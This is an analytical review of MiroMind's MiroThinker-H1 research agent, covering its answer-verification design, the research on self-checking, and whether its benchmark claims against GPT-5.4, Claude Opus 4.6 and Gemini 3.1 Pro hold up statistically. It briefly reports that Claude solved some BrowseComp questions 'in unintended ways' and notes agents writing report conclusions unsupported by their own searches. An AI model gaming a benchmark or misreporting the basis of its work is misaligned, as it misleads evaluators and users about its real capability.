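| Kimi K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 | 38.2 / 6.3 | 6.2 / 5.8 |
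| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 | 18.8 / 9.7 | 9.7 / 7.9 |

The Qwen3 model in this test is the same size as MiroThinker-1.7. All three models needed far fewer calls to check a BrowseComp answer than to find one, but the difference was much smaller on GAIA. Zeng and colleagues used no verifier on another search benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch, because checking its answers was about as hard as finding them.

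This argument applies less well to open-ended research. Wei points out that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence but testing it would take years. A research report on the diet would have no list of clues to check an answer against. A checker would have to verify each statement, judge how the report weighed conflicting studies and notice any important study it left out. Forecasts are even harder to check, because no source can confirm next month's gold price today. A checker could compare the reasoning behind two forecasts, but the better-argued one might still be wrong.

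### Choosing among several attempts

Checking an answer may take little work and still be inaccurate. A checker's value depends on how often it accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose an agent finds the right bridge in 40% of its attempts. It tries up to four times, stopping when the checker accepts an answer, and returns its last answer if the checker accepts none.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy, up to four attempts | Final accuracy, no limit |
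|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40% | 40% |
| Poor | 95% | 70% | 47.4% | 47.5% |
| Good | 95% | 5% | 81.9% | 92.7% |

At least one of four attempts would be right 87% of the time, so the good checker gets most of the possible benefit. The poor checker usually accepts the first answer, so extra attempts barely help.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, give the general rule. With unlimited attempts, accuracy approaches the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right:

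precision = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Here p is the chance that an attempt is right, a is the share of right answers the checker accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The good checker's precision is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03), or about 93%. Precision also depends on how hard the question is. If the agent were right in only 5% of attempts, the same checker's precision would drop to 50%, because it would see many more wrong answers and accept more of them by mistake.

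H1 compares candidate answers instead of taking the first acceptable one, but it still has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Choosing the most common answer is a poor substitute for that ability. Zeng and colleagues found that Kimi K2 reached the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on about 34% of BrowseComp questions, but its most common answer was right on only about 12%.

Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-4.5 scored higher, with fewer extra tool calls, when it checked its existing attempts than when it made more of them. Choosing an answer by vote among eight attempts gave a score of 35.7%. Increasing the number of attempts to 32 raised the score to 40.8% and took about 560 more tool calls. Having the model check the original eight raised it to 45% and took about 100 more. The sample had only 100 questions, so the difference of about four points between the two methods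 could be chance, but the saving in tool calls is large.

They also found that Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained specifically for research, was a poor verifier. When they had GLM-4.5 check its answers instead, accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 43% to 69%. Training a model to search well evidently doesn't guarantee that it will check answers well, which makes it more important to know how MiroMind trained H1's verifiers.

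*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) may describe the closest published method to H1's audit of evidence. A language model splits the question into conditions, searches for evidence on each one and marks each condition as supported, not found or contradicted. The system returns the answer with the largest share of supported conditions. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 60.5% with four and 70% with sixteen. Across four benchmarks, when at least one of four attempts was right, the method picked a right answer about 91% of the time.

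Checking each condition separately helps because a wrong answer can satisfy many of them. In a small sample, GPT-5-mini marked 43% of the conditions for its wrong answers as supported, and Gemini-3-flash marked 81%. Missing evidence also has to count against an answer. When Zhao and colleagues counted "not found" as "supported", GPT-5-mini's score with four attempts fell to 50.5%, barely better than with no checking.

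These results only modestly support MiroMind's contrast between the best-supported answer and the most confident one. With four attempts, choosing the answer in which GPT-5-mini reported the most confidence scored 59.5%, one point less than checking every condition. The gap grew with more attempts, so checking the evidence probably matters most for systems like H1 that can use a lot of compute on a question.

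### Can a model catch its own mistakes?

Since H1 is built on MiroThinker-1.7, the same model, or a closely related one, probably does the checking. The main objection to this design is that whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to miss it. If the model misreads the clue about the botany prize and searches the wrong country's winners, it may well misread it the same way when it checks.

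Lu and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared 37 models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checks by a model from another family. A model accepted another model's errors more often when their solutions were more similar. Self-checking barely helped Qwen3, the family MiroThinker-1.7 comes from. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because Qwen3 already checks its work while solving a problem, which it did in 96% of its outputs.

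Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found a similar problem with questions about medical images. Six models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average, and each was more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other models. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help much, since the model repeated the error or gave a compatible answer 79% of the time. A panel of different models may also be less independent than it seems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that nine leading models acting as judges count as only about two independent votes, because they tend to make the same errors.

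The best reply is that these checkers had little new information. Lu and colleagues' models worked without web searches, and the medical models looked at the same image again. A research agent can search for new evidence. *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* (Wan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as both the agent and the checker.

| Method of checking | Wrong answers caught |
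|---|---|
| Judge the answer without further research | 14% |
| Research the answer as a whole | 48% |
| Find weak points and research narrow questions about them | 71% |

A checker that researched the whole answer tended to redo the task and repeat the original errors. The best method asked at most three narrow questions, such as whether a particular source contained a particular claim. Jin and colleagues also had some success by turning an answer into a small visual test that could prove it wrong. The test caught 24% of the wrong answers the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12% of the right ones.

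The objection is therefore strong against a verifier that only rereads the agent's work, but weaker against one that uses narrow questions and looks for new evidence. MiroMind seems to accept part of this, since it calls relying solely on the model's own reasoning "a fragile assumption" in its release post and includes feedback from the environment in local verification. Bai and colleagues don't say whether the global verifier runs new searches. Even if it does, it could still misread the question or find two web pages that copied the same error.

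Checking can also do harm by rejecting right answers. About a quarter of the rejections by Wan and colleagues' best checker were of right answers. When the agent used the checker's feedback to try again, accuracy on GAIA rose from about 52% to 60% by the fourth round, then fell slightly. On BrowseComp it rose from 5% to 10%, then fell to 9%. The early rounds corrected many wrong answers, but later rounds corrected fewer while the checker kept rejecting some right ones. MiroMind reports that H1's BrowseComp score was still rising at its largest compute budget, so H1 may have avoided this problem there, but we can't tell how without knowing its stopping rule.

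### Checking evidence is different from proof

MiroMind sometimes makes a much stronger promise in its publicity. On 12 March, the day after the release date on its website, MiroMind (2026) announced that three scientists were joining its leadership. In the announcement, the company described its mission as building systems whose outputs are "formally verifiable", and called its planned solver "provably right".

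In formal verification, a person or an AI model writes a statement and its proof in a precise language, and a small program checks that every line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program rejects any proof with an invalid step, however unreliable the author is. The formal statement may fail to capture what someone wanted to prove, but the check itself doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

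H1's verifiers depend on that kind of judgement. Mathematical rules can't prove that a flood destroyed the Varn Bridge in 1893, so a checker has to find sources and decide whether to believe them. A clear trail of evidence would let a reader repeat the check, but the sources could still be wrong.

Kaiyu Yang, a researcher in formal proof, was joining MiroMind to set up a new Verifiable AI Lab, and the announcement links "machine-checkable correctness guarantees" to that lab. Its planned subjects include computer code and mathematical proof, where such guarantees are possible. Neither the technical report nor the release post describes the lab's work as part of H1. The release post describes a move to "verifiable accuracy", but H1's verification relies on a model to assess the evidence, and that model can be wrong.

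## How H1 compares with rival systems on web research

MiroMind supports its claim that H1 leads the industry in web research with a table of scores from two tests. On BrowseComp, it lists H1 at 88.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9, Claude Opus 4.6 at 84.0 and GPT-5.4 at 82.7. On BrowseComp-ZH, it lists H1 at 84.4 and the nearest rival, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro, at 82.4, but gives no scores for the three American models. The widest version of the headline claim involves six comparisons on these tests, and MiroMind gives scores for both systems in only three of them.

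The American models were all less than five weeks old when H1 came out, and BrowseComp scores were rising so fast that a company could easily hold first place for only a couple of weeks. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, had scored 65.8. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and, in its announcement, *Claude Opus 4.6*, claimed the best BrowseComp performance of any model. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, a page in the research group Epoch AI's model catalogue, and GPT-5.4 came out in early March.

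### Where the rivals' scores come from

MiroMind took these rivals' scores from the companies that made them instead of testing the systems itself, and all three figures match what those companies first published. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), gives 85.9, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* gives 82.7. Claude's figure is slightly out of date. Anthropic lowered it from 83.97 to 83.73 on 6 March, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026), after a better check for cheating found three more questions that Claude had solved in unintended ways. The change is too small to affect the ranking.

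The companies used different tools and settings to get these scores.

| System | BrowseComp | Tools | Effort and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2 | Search, page extracts, code | 64 times a base amount of computation |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 | Search, page browsing, Python | "High" thinking setting |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7 | Search, page fetching, code | Maximum effort, thinking mode off, up to 10 million tokens |
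| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | ChatGPT's search tool | Highest effort setting |

OpenAI warns that the gap between its own GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 scores partly reflects changes in its search system and in the web itself, because it tested GPT-5.4 later and with a longer list of blocked websites. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable because their search engines, methods of shortening a long history and perhaps graders also differ.

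Some of these differences favour the rivals. Anthropic reports the best of several single-agent configurations, which tends to raise the score, and it turned off Claude's thinking mode because Claude did better without it. MiroMind, by contrast, says it averages over repeated runs.

A cleaner test would run every system with the same search engine, blocked sites and grader. MiroMind already had much of what it needed to do this, since its GitHub instructions show how to run its agent software with Claude 3.7 or GPT-5 in place of MiroThinker. The test would still favor MiroMind's models, which were trained to use that software. But readers could compare its results with the existing ones to see how much of H1's lead depends on the set-up.

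### GPT-5.4 Pro had already scored higher

GPT-5.4 Pro already had a higher published BrowseComp score than H1 when H1 came out. OpenAI's announcement reports 82.7 for GPT-5.4 and 89.3 for GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive version meant for the hardest tasks. OpenAI promised to keep GPT-5.2 Thinking available for another three months, until 5 June, so it probably released both models around 5 March, about six days before MiroMind's release. MiroMind cites the same announcement as its source for GPT-5.4, but its table includes only the lower score.

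GPT-5.4 Pro is a closer match for H1 than standard GPT-5.4 is, because Pro and H1 are both versions of cheaper models that use extra computation to get better answers. Comparing H1 only with standard GPT-5.4 therefore makes H1 look better than it should. Price could be a reason to leave Pro out, since OpenAI charges $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens for it, twelve times its prices for GPT-5.4, but H1 also differs from its base model in this way.

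Anthropic had also published a result for a multi-agent setup, in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 divides up the question and other copies search for the answers to each part. Each searching copy has its own 200,000-token context, so the coordinating copy doesn't have to hold everything the others read. Anthropic reports a score of 86.6 for this setup, nearly three points above its best single-agent result.

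The table shows how H1 ranks once these configurations are included, along with the score it got on its default budget.

| System and configuration | BrowseComp |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3 |
| MiroThinker-H1, 64× budget | 88.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, team of agents | 86.6 |
| MiroThinker-H1, 16× budget (default) | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single agent | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 |

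MiroMind claimed in its release post that H1 outperformed every major model on both browsing tests. For BrowseComp, that was false when the post came out. In the technical report, MiroMind claimed only that H1 scored higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. That is correct for H1 with the 64× budget, even when Claude runs as a team of agents.

### What four times the computation added

MiroMind says its default budget for all benchmarks is 16×, but the table comparing H1 with its rivals lists the 64× score for BrowseComp without noting the larger budget. At 16×, H1 only ties with Gemini 3.1 Pro on BrowseComp.

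Going from 16× to 64× means doubling the budget twice, so the gain per doubling is

(88.2 − 85.9) / log₂(64/16) = 2.3 / 2 = 1.15 points.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, according to Anthropic's system card, so 2.3 points is about 29 more right answers, or roughly a sixth of the questions that H1 got wrong at 16×.

MiroMind describes the growth as log-linear, meaning each doubling adds about the same number of points. If that continued, doubling once more to 128× would bring H1 level with GPT-5.4 Pro. Reaching 99%, the figure in MiroMind's slogan, would take more than nine doublings from 64×, or about 43,000 times the base amount. The curve would probably flatten long before then, because the remaining questions are the hardest.

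MiroMind doesn't give the size of the base budget, so it is hard to say whether 64× is a lot. The budget presumably counts tokens, since MiroMind describes the curve as one of "token scaling". A base of 100,000 tokens would make the 64× budget 6.4 million, less than the 10 million that Anthropic allowed Claude, while a base of a million would make it 64 million. The technical report also gives no price or running time per question, so a buyer couldn't work out how much money or time the extra 2.3 points require.

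More computation helps the rivals too. Anthropic found that Claude's score rose meaningfully when the company raised the token limit from 1 million to 10 million. Claude stayed under the limit on most questions, but the higher limit made a substantial difference on very hard ones. At the same average number of tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 20 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5. MiroMind has not published a similar comparison between H1 and its rivals, which would show whether H1 uses computation better or simply uses more of it.

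### How much of the lead could be chance

Suppose every company had used the same tools and budget. The scores would still depend partly on which questions happened to be in the test, and another 1,266 questions of the same kind would give slightly different results. The standard error measures the typical size of this effect. For a system that answers a share p of n questions correctly, it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

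H1's standard error is √(0.882 × 0.118 / 1,266), or about 0.9 points, so a range of two standard errors either way runs from roughly 86.4 to 90.0. If MiroMind averaged three runs of H1, as it did for MiroThinker-1.7, the error would be somewhat smaller, but it couldn't fall below about 0.5 points. Averaging runs reduces the random variation in H1's results on each question, but not the error that comes from the choice of questions.

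A rival's score also has a standard error. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than the standard error of either score.

| H1 (64×) compared with | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | −1.1 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, team of agents | +1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
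| Claude Opus 4.6, single agent | +4.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 |

Researchers usually call a difference real only if the value in the last column is about 2 or more. H1's leads over GPT-5.4 and a single Claude agent are well above that threshold, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, though differences in tools and budget may explain them. Its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is below the threshold. If the two systems were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in twelve. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over H1 could also easily be due to chance.

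This calculation is rather cautious because it doesn't account for both systems having answered the same questions. A hard question tends to be hard for every system, and only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better.

H1 leads Gemini by about 29 questions, but how certain that lead is depends on how many questions only one of them got right. If H1 alone was right on 45 questions and Gemini alone on 16, the standard error of the gap is about √(45 + 16), or 7.8 questions. The lead is then 3.7 times its standard error and almost certainly real. If those counts were 150 and 121, the standard error would be about √(150 + 121), or 16.5 questions, and the lead would be only 1.8 times its standard error. Both cases would produce almost exactly the published scores, and MiroMind and Google have not published the question-by-question results needed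 to distinguish them, only totals for this comparison.

### The gaps on BrowseComp-ZH

The Chinese test is much smaller, with 289 questions. H1's standard error there is about 2.1 points, and the standard error of the difference between H1 and Seed-2.0-Pro is about 3.1. H1's lead of 2.0 points is about six questions. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about half the time, so the scores are very weak evidence that H1 is better than Seed-2.0-Pro.

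The missing scores are a bigger problem, because MiroMind could list only older models from the American companies: Gemini 3 Pro at 66.8, GPT-5 at 65.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.4. These are far below H1's 84.4, but the same models had also been far behind on BrowseComp. Google's score there then rose by about 27 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's by about 28 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, and Anthropic's by about 16 between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor.

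If the Chinese scores had risen by as much, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 would both be above 90, and Claude Opus 4.6 would be at about 79. This is a rough guess, since skill at searching the English web may not fully carry over to Chinese. Seed-2.0-Pro scores five points higher on BrowseComp-ZH than on BrowseComp, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 also did better on the Chinese test. Still, the estimate suggests that H1 could well be behind two of the three American rivals in Chinese, and MiroMind has published nothing that rules this out.

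### GAIA and SEAL-0, where H1 leads older models

MiroMind's table also covers five other tests of research and general problem-solving. (The technical report names two more, WebWalkerQA and FRAMES, among its benchmarks, but the table has no scores for them.)

| Test | H1 | Best rival in MiroMind's table | Rival released |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 88.5 | GPT-5, 76.4 | August 2025 |
| SEAL-0 | 61.3 | Kimi-K2.5, 57.4 | January 2026 |
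| xbench-DeepSearch | 72.0 | GPT-5, 75.0 | August 2025 |
| DeepSearchQA | 80.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 91.3 | February 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 47.7 | Seed-2.0-Pro, 54.2 | February 2026 |

H1's biggest lead is on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, where MiroMind claims a new state of the art. The lead is large partly because the only outside systems with GAIA scores in the table, GPT-5 and Tongyi DeepResearch, date from 2025. GPT-5 came out seven months before H1, and even MiroThinker-1.7-mini beats it, with a score of 80.3. The table has no GAIA scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6.

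A model with an empty cell might do well or badly. Princeton University's *Provider*, a page of agent test results, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 76.2% on GAIA, about the same as the figure MiroMind gives for GPT-5. That is some evidence that H1 would lead the newer models as well. But the software around a model affects its score, and the software behind Princeton's figure may suit Gemini less well than MiroMind's suits H1.

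MiroMind gives differing descriptions of which GAIA questions it used. The technical report says the results cover the complete test set, but GitHub lists the same MiroThinker-1.7 score, 82.7, under "GAIA-Val-165", the 165 questions of the validation set. MiroMind had tested version 1.0 on a text-only subset of 103 questions. It does not say which set GPT-5's 76.4 comes from, so that score and MiroThinker-1.7's may not cover the same questions. MiroThinker cannot process the images, audio or video in some GAIA tasks, so MiroMind first had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn these files into written descriptions.

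SEAL-0 is a set of 111 questions on which web sources conflict. H1 leads its closest rival there, Kimi-K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by 3.9 points, or only about four questions. Kimi-K2.5 was about six weeks old, so that comparison is reasonably up to date. But the American models in this column, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all had successors by March.

### Where H1 trails

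H1 scores 47.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, below Claude Opus 4.6 (53.1), GPT-5.4 (52.1) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (51.4). It also trails Seed-2.0-Pro and three Chinese models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.0, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B), which puts it eighth in MiroMind's table.

These scores don't all cover the same questions. MiroMind used the 2,158 questions that need only text, while Anthropic and Google used the full exam of 2,500, which includes questions with images. OpenAI doesn't say which set it used. This difference is unlikely to explain H1's deficit, because the rivals would have needed to do unusually well on the questions with images. Anthropic's corrected score for Claude, 53.0%, means 1,325 right answers. If Claude had done no better than H1 on the text questions, it would have got about 1,029 of those right and needed another 296 from the 342 questions with images, a success rate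 of 86%. The same calculation for Gemini gives 75%. Both models almost certainly beat H1 on the text questions too, though we can't tell by how much.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a much larger lead on DeepSearchQA, at 91.3 to H1's 80.6. This benchmark has 900 tasks, many of which ask for a complete list of answers. Anthropic reports its result as an F1 score, which combines the share of listed items that are right (precision, P) with the share of right items that the agent found (recall, R):

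F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the correct list has ten items and an agent returns nine of them plus one wrong one, precision and recall are both 0.9, and so is F1. A stricter grader that accepted only a perfect list would score the same answer zero. MiroMind doesn't say which method it used. If it also used F1, H1 is nearly 11 points behind. If it used the stricter method, the two scores aren't comparable and the real gap is smaller. Anthropic's team of Claude agents scored slightly higher still, with an F1 of 92.5.

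On xbench-DeepSearch, H1 is three points behind GPT-5, the oldest of the American models in the table. MiroMind presents this as narrowing the gap. That is true of its own progress, but the result is awkward for a system that MiroMind says leads the industry. The table has no xbench-DeepSearch scores for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6.

Verification may partly explain H1's weaker results, since it should help most when answers are easy to check. Zeng and colleagues found that answers on xbench-DeepSearch are not easy to check. On Humanity's Last Exam, a checker that lacks the expert knowledge to answer a question may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer. On DeepSearchQA, a verifier can confirm each item on a list fairly easily, but it has to search to discover that one is missing.

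## How H1 does on science, finance, medicine and long reports

FrontierScience is the third benchmark in MiroMind's headline claim, but the evidence for the claim is weaker there than in web research. The technical report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, gives scores only for the Olympiad part, and its scores for the three American rivals are from older versions.

### How OpenAI built and graded FrontierScience

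OpenAI announced the benchmark on 16 December 2025 in *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks*. It covers physics, chemistry and biology. (MiroMind's release post treats it as a test of "advanced mathematics" as well, which is not one of its subjects.)

The Olympiad part has 100 public questions written by former olympiad medallists and national coaches, according to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026). One question describes two bodies circling each other and asks where a third could stay in place relative to them. The answer is a short formula, and GPT-5 judges whether a model's formula is equivalent to it. OpenAI kept hundreds of other questions private so it can check later whether the public ones have leaked into training data.

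The Research part has 60 public problems by working scientists, each meant to take a specialist at least three to five hours. In one, the model has to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a pigment molecule alters its properties. No single phrase could answer that, so the scientists wrote a ten-point marking scheme. An answer earns one point for explaining why the usual way of making the pigment gives chemists little control over those atoms, but only half a point for mentioning the method's limits in general terms. GPT-5 grades the answers, and a score of at least seven counts as a success.

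The Research part is much harder. GPT-5.2, the best model in OpenAI's first tests, scored 77% on the Olympiad part and 25% on the Research part.

### A lead of two questions

| System | FrontierScience-Olympiad |
|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.1 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4 |

H1's lead over GPT-5.2 is about two questions out of 100. By the same rough calculation as for BrowseComp, the standard error of the difference is 5.9 points, so two equally good systems would show a gap at least as large as H1's lead about three-quarters of the time. Even H1's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 is about 1.2 standard errors.

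The conditions also favoured H1. OpenAI ran its tests without web browsing, while H1 could search the web and run code. The test may be unusually hard for OpenAI's models, too, because Wang, Lin and colleagues threw out or rewrote draft questions that the company's internal models had answered correctly. Either difference could change the score by two questions.

MiroMind lists GPT-5.2's score of 77.1 under the "high" setting, but OpenAI got it with a more expensive setting called "xhigh". Extra thinking raised the model's score from 67.5 to 77.1. As with GPT-5.4 Pro, the expensive setting is the fairer comparison for H1, but the label makes it look as if H1 beat a cheaper one.

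### The missing Research score

The text of MiroMind's release post gives no number to support the claim that H1 also leads on the Research part. The nearest substitute is Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* page, which collects published results and has entries dated May 2026. Seed-2.0-Pro ranks first there at 33.4, followed by GPT-5.2 at 25.2, Claude Opus 4.6 at 23.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 20. MiroThinker-1.7 scored 8.8. Neither H1 nor GPT-5.4 is among the leading entries.

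A page like this can mix results from different set-ups, though its figure for GPT-5.2 matches OpenAI's. If its figure for MiroThinker-1.7 is roughly right, the open model solved about five of the 60 problems. H1 would have to solve more than 15 to pass GPT-5.2 and more than 20 to pass Seed-2.0-Pro. H1 scored 7.5 points more than MiroThinker-1.7 on the Olympiad part, but it would need a gain more than three times as large to lead on the Research part, which has no short answers for a checker to test.

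MiroMind may have scored the test differently. If it averaged the points instead of counting answers with seven or more, a model that earned six points on every problem would get 60% instead of zero. That score could be used to rank H1 only if MiroMind had scored the rivals the same way. Readers can't check the claim without a score and the method used to calculate it.

### Finance, medicine and chemistry

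Besides FrontierScience-Olympiad, Bai and colleagues report three other specialist tests, and they say that H1 has the best result on three of the four. The newest American models have no scores on these tests either.

| Test | H1 | Best rival in MiroMind's table | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinSearchComp | 73.9 | GPT-5.2, 73.8 | +0.1 |
| MedBrowseComp | 56.5 | Qwen3.5-397B, 47.9 | +8.6 |
| SUPERChem | 51.3 | Gemini 3 Pro, 63.2 | −11.9 |

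ByteDance's *Seed1.8 Model Card* (2026) describes FinSearchComp as a set of tasks from a financial analyst's daily work, such as finding figures in company reports and calculating with them. MiroMind used two groups of these tasks and says in its release post that H1 "leads the field". The lead is 0.1 points, or one question in a thousand. This is effectively a tie, since even a test with a thousand questions would have a standard error of about two points for the difference.

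A system can also score high in finance with weak evidence. *FinFIRST* (2026), a later test of financial search, has 123 tasks and grades the research behind each answer. About 17% of the attempts that reached the right answer lacked a complete chain of evidence. Claude Opus 5, the best model, scored 87.6% on individual requirements but 69.1% under the strictest pass rule. Such a test would suit H1 better than FinSearchComp, because MiroMind designed H1 to return the answer with the most complete evidence.

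MedBrowseComp has chains of questions about cancer trials and drugs. In one chain, the agent must find an ingredient of the more effective treatment in a trial, then the company that most recently won US approval for that ingredient, then the company's opening share price on the day of approval. The only outside model in MiroMind's comparison is Qwen3.5-397B, which MiroMind tested itself.

*MedBrowseComp* (Chen, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 605 questions and a smaller set of 50 for systems that are expensive or awkward to test. Published scores can come from either set; *MedResearcher-R1* (2025), for example, used the 50. MiroMind probably used the larger set, because three runs of 50 questions could average 56.0 or 56.7 but not the reported 56.5. On 605 questions, H1's lead over Qwen is about three standard errors if the questions are treated as independent. The true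 figure is lower because the questions come in groups of five about the same trial, but the lead is probably real.

This lead is over only one model, though. In May 2025, OpenAI's deep research agent had already answered about half of the smaller set correctly. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but OpenAI and Google had much stronger agents by March 2026, and any of them might have scored above 56.5.

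SUPERChem tests chemistry reasoning, and MiroMind used only the questions without images. H1 came fourth, behind Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 (58.0) and Seed-2.0-Pro (53.0).

### How a language model grades a long report

Many people use research agents to write reports rather than to find a single fact. MiroMind tested report writing with 50 research tasks, which it generated and graded using the method from *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). These are the first results in this section that compare H1 with products built on the newest models.

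In this method, a language model first invents people with particular jobs and writes research tasks those people might need done. The software then discards any task that a model can do well without searching. In the original study, 155 tasks survived, and seven experts with doctorates reviewed them. At least four of the experts approved 80% of the tasks.

Each report gets two scores. For quality, a language model grades it on coverage, insight, following instructions and clarity, and on one to three extra qualities that the model chooses for that task. The model also sets the weights. If W_d is the weight of quality d, w_{d,c} is the weight of criterion c within it, and s_{d,c} is the mark out of ten for that criterion, then

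S_quality = Σ_d W_d Σ_c w_{d,c} s_{d,c}.

Imagine a report that compares how three countries subsidise electric cars:

| Quality | Weight | Mark | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.25 | 8 | 2.00 |
| Insight | 0.25 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.15 | 9 | 1.35 |
| Clarity | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Comparison between countries | 0.25 | 6 | 1.50 |

The total is 7.5 out of ten, or 75 on MiroMind's scale. If the model had swapped the weights for clarity and comparison, the same report would have scored 79.5. The same weights apply to every system on a given task, but different weights could favour a different system.

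To score factuality, an agent extracts the report's checkable statements, searches the web for evidence and labels each statement right, wrong or unknown. The score is the share labelled right. A report with 80 right statements, 5 wrong and 15 unknown scores 80%, so an unconfirmed statement lowers the score as much as a false one.

Yibo Wang and colleagues compared this agent with human experts on 80 statements and found 73% agreement. They then had an expert re-examine 20 of the disagreements with help from GPT-5.2, and the expert sided with the agent in 70% of them. This suggests the agent is better than the 73% figure implies, but the evidence is modest because the agent runs on GPT-5-mini, which comes from the same company as GPT-5.2.

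### First on quality, second overall

| System | Quality | Factuality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.4 Deep Research | 76.4 | 85.5 | 81.0 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.8 | 79.1 | 78.0 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 76.5 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro Deep Research | 72.3 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 Deep Research | 76.0 | 64.1 | 70.0 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 Research | 69.9 | 66.2 | 68.0 |

H1 leads ChatGPT by 0.4 points on report quality, which MiroMind calls "state-of-the-art". When Yibo Wang and colleagues had the same judge grade the same reports three times, the standard deviation was as high as 0.8 points on this scale. H1's lead could therefore disappear if MiroMind graded the reports again.

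ChatGPT's lead on factuality is much larger, even though verification is H1's selling point. On average, the checker failed to confirm about 21% of the statements in H1's reports and 14.5% of those in ChatGPT's.

H1 beat MiroThinker-1.7 by 14.2 points on BrowseComp, but by only 0.3 on report quality and 0.6 on factuality. This fits the argument that verification helps less with open-ended research.

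The test isn't independent of MiroMind. Yibo Wang and colleagues wrote *DeepResearchEval* at Nanyang Technological University and at Infinity Lab, part of Shanda Group, whose founder also founded MiroMind. Two months later, a MiroMind paper listed five of *DeepResearchEval*'s ten authors as company staff. One of them, Lidong Bing, is also an author of H1's technical report. The test's fact-checking agent runs on MiroFlow, MiroMind's agent software.

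There is little sign that these links helped H1. The original study didn't include MiroThinker and ranked Google's agent first on quality. When MiroMind used the method, ChatGPT came first overall.

### MiroEval, a test by the maker of three contestants

*MiroEval* (Ye, Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a MiroMind paper, presents a benchmark of 100 research tasks and results for 13 systems, including three versions of MiroThinker. Seventy tasks are text only, and 30 come with attachments such as images, PDFs and spreadsheets.

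Ye and colleagues score quality and factuality much as *DeepResearchEval* does, and add a third score for the research process. The overall score is the average of the three. H1 came first with 76.6, ahead of OpenAI Deep Research at 74.8 and MiroThinker-1.7 at 74.3.

To score the process, a language model breaks the record of a search into steps. It rates the search on breadth, depth and efficiency, on whether the agent refined its conclusions, and on how critically the agent treated sources. It then compares the search with the report to check that the report includes the important findings, that the search supports the report's conclusions, and that the agent dealt with contradictions between sources.

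This can expose faults that don't show in a finished report. An agent might search carefully but then write its conclusions from memory, and if they happened to be true, both of the other scores could be high. The problem seems to be common. On text tasks, H1 scored 63.3 for tracing conclusions back to the search, the highest of all 13 systems, while OpenAI scored 59.0 and Claude 47.1.

OpenAI's agent did slightly better than H1 on search, at 72.0 to 70.4. H1 scored higher on how well its report matched its search, at 78.9 to 74.1. An audit of the evidence should help with that match, so the result gives some support to MiroMind's design. But MiroThinker-1.7, which has no such audit, also beat OpenAI's agent on this measure, with 75.2, so the verifiers can explain only part of H1's lead.

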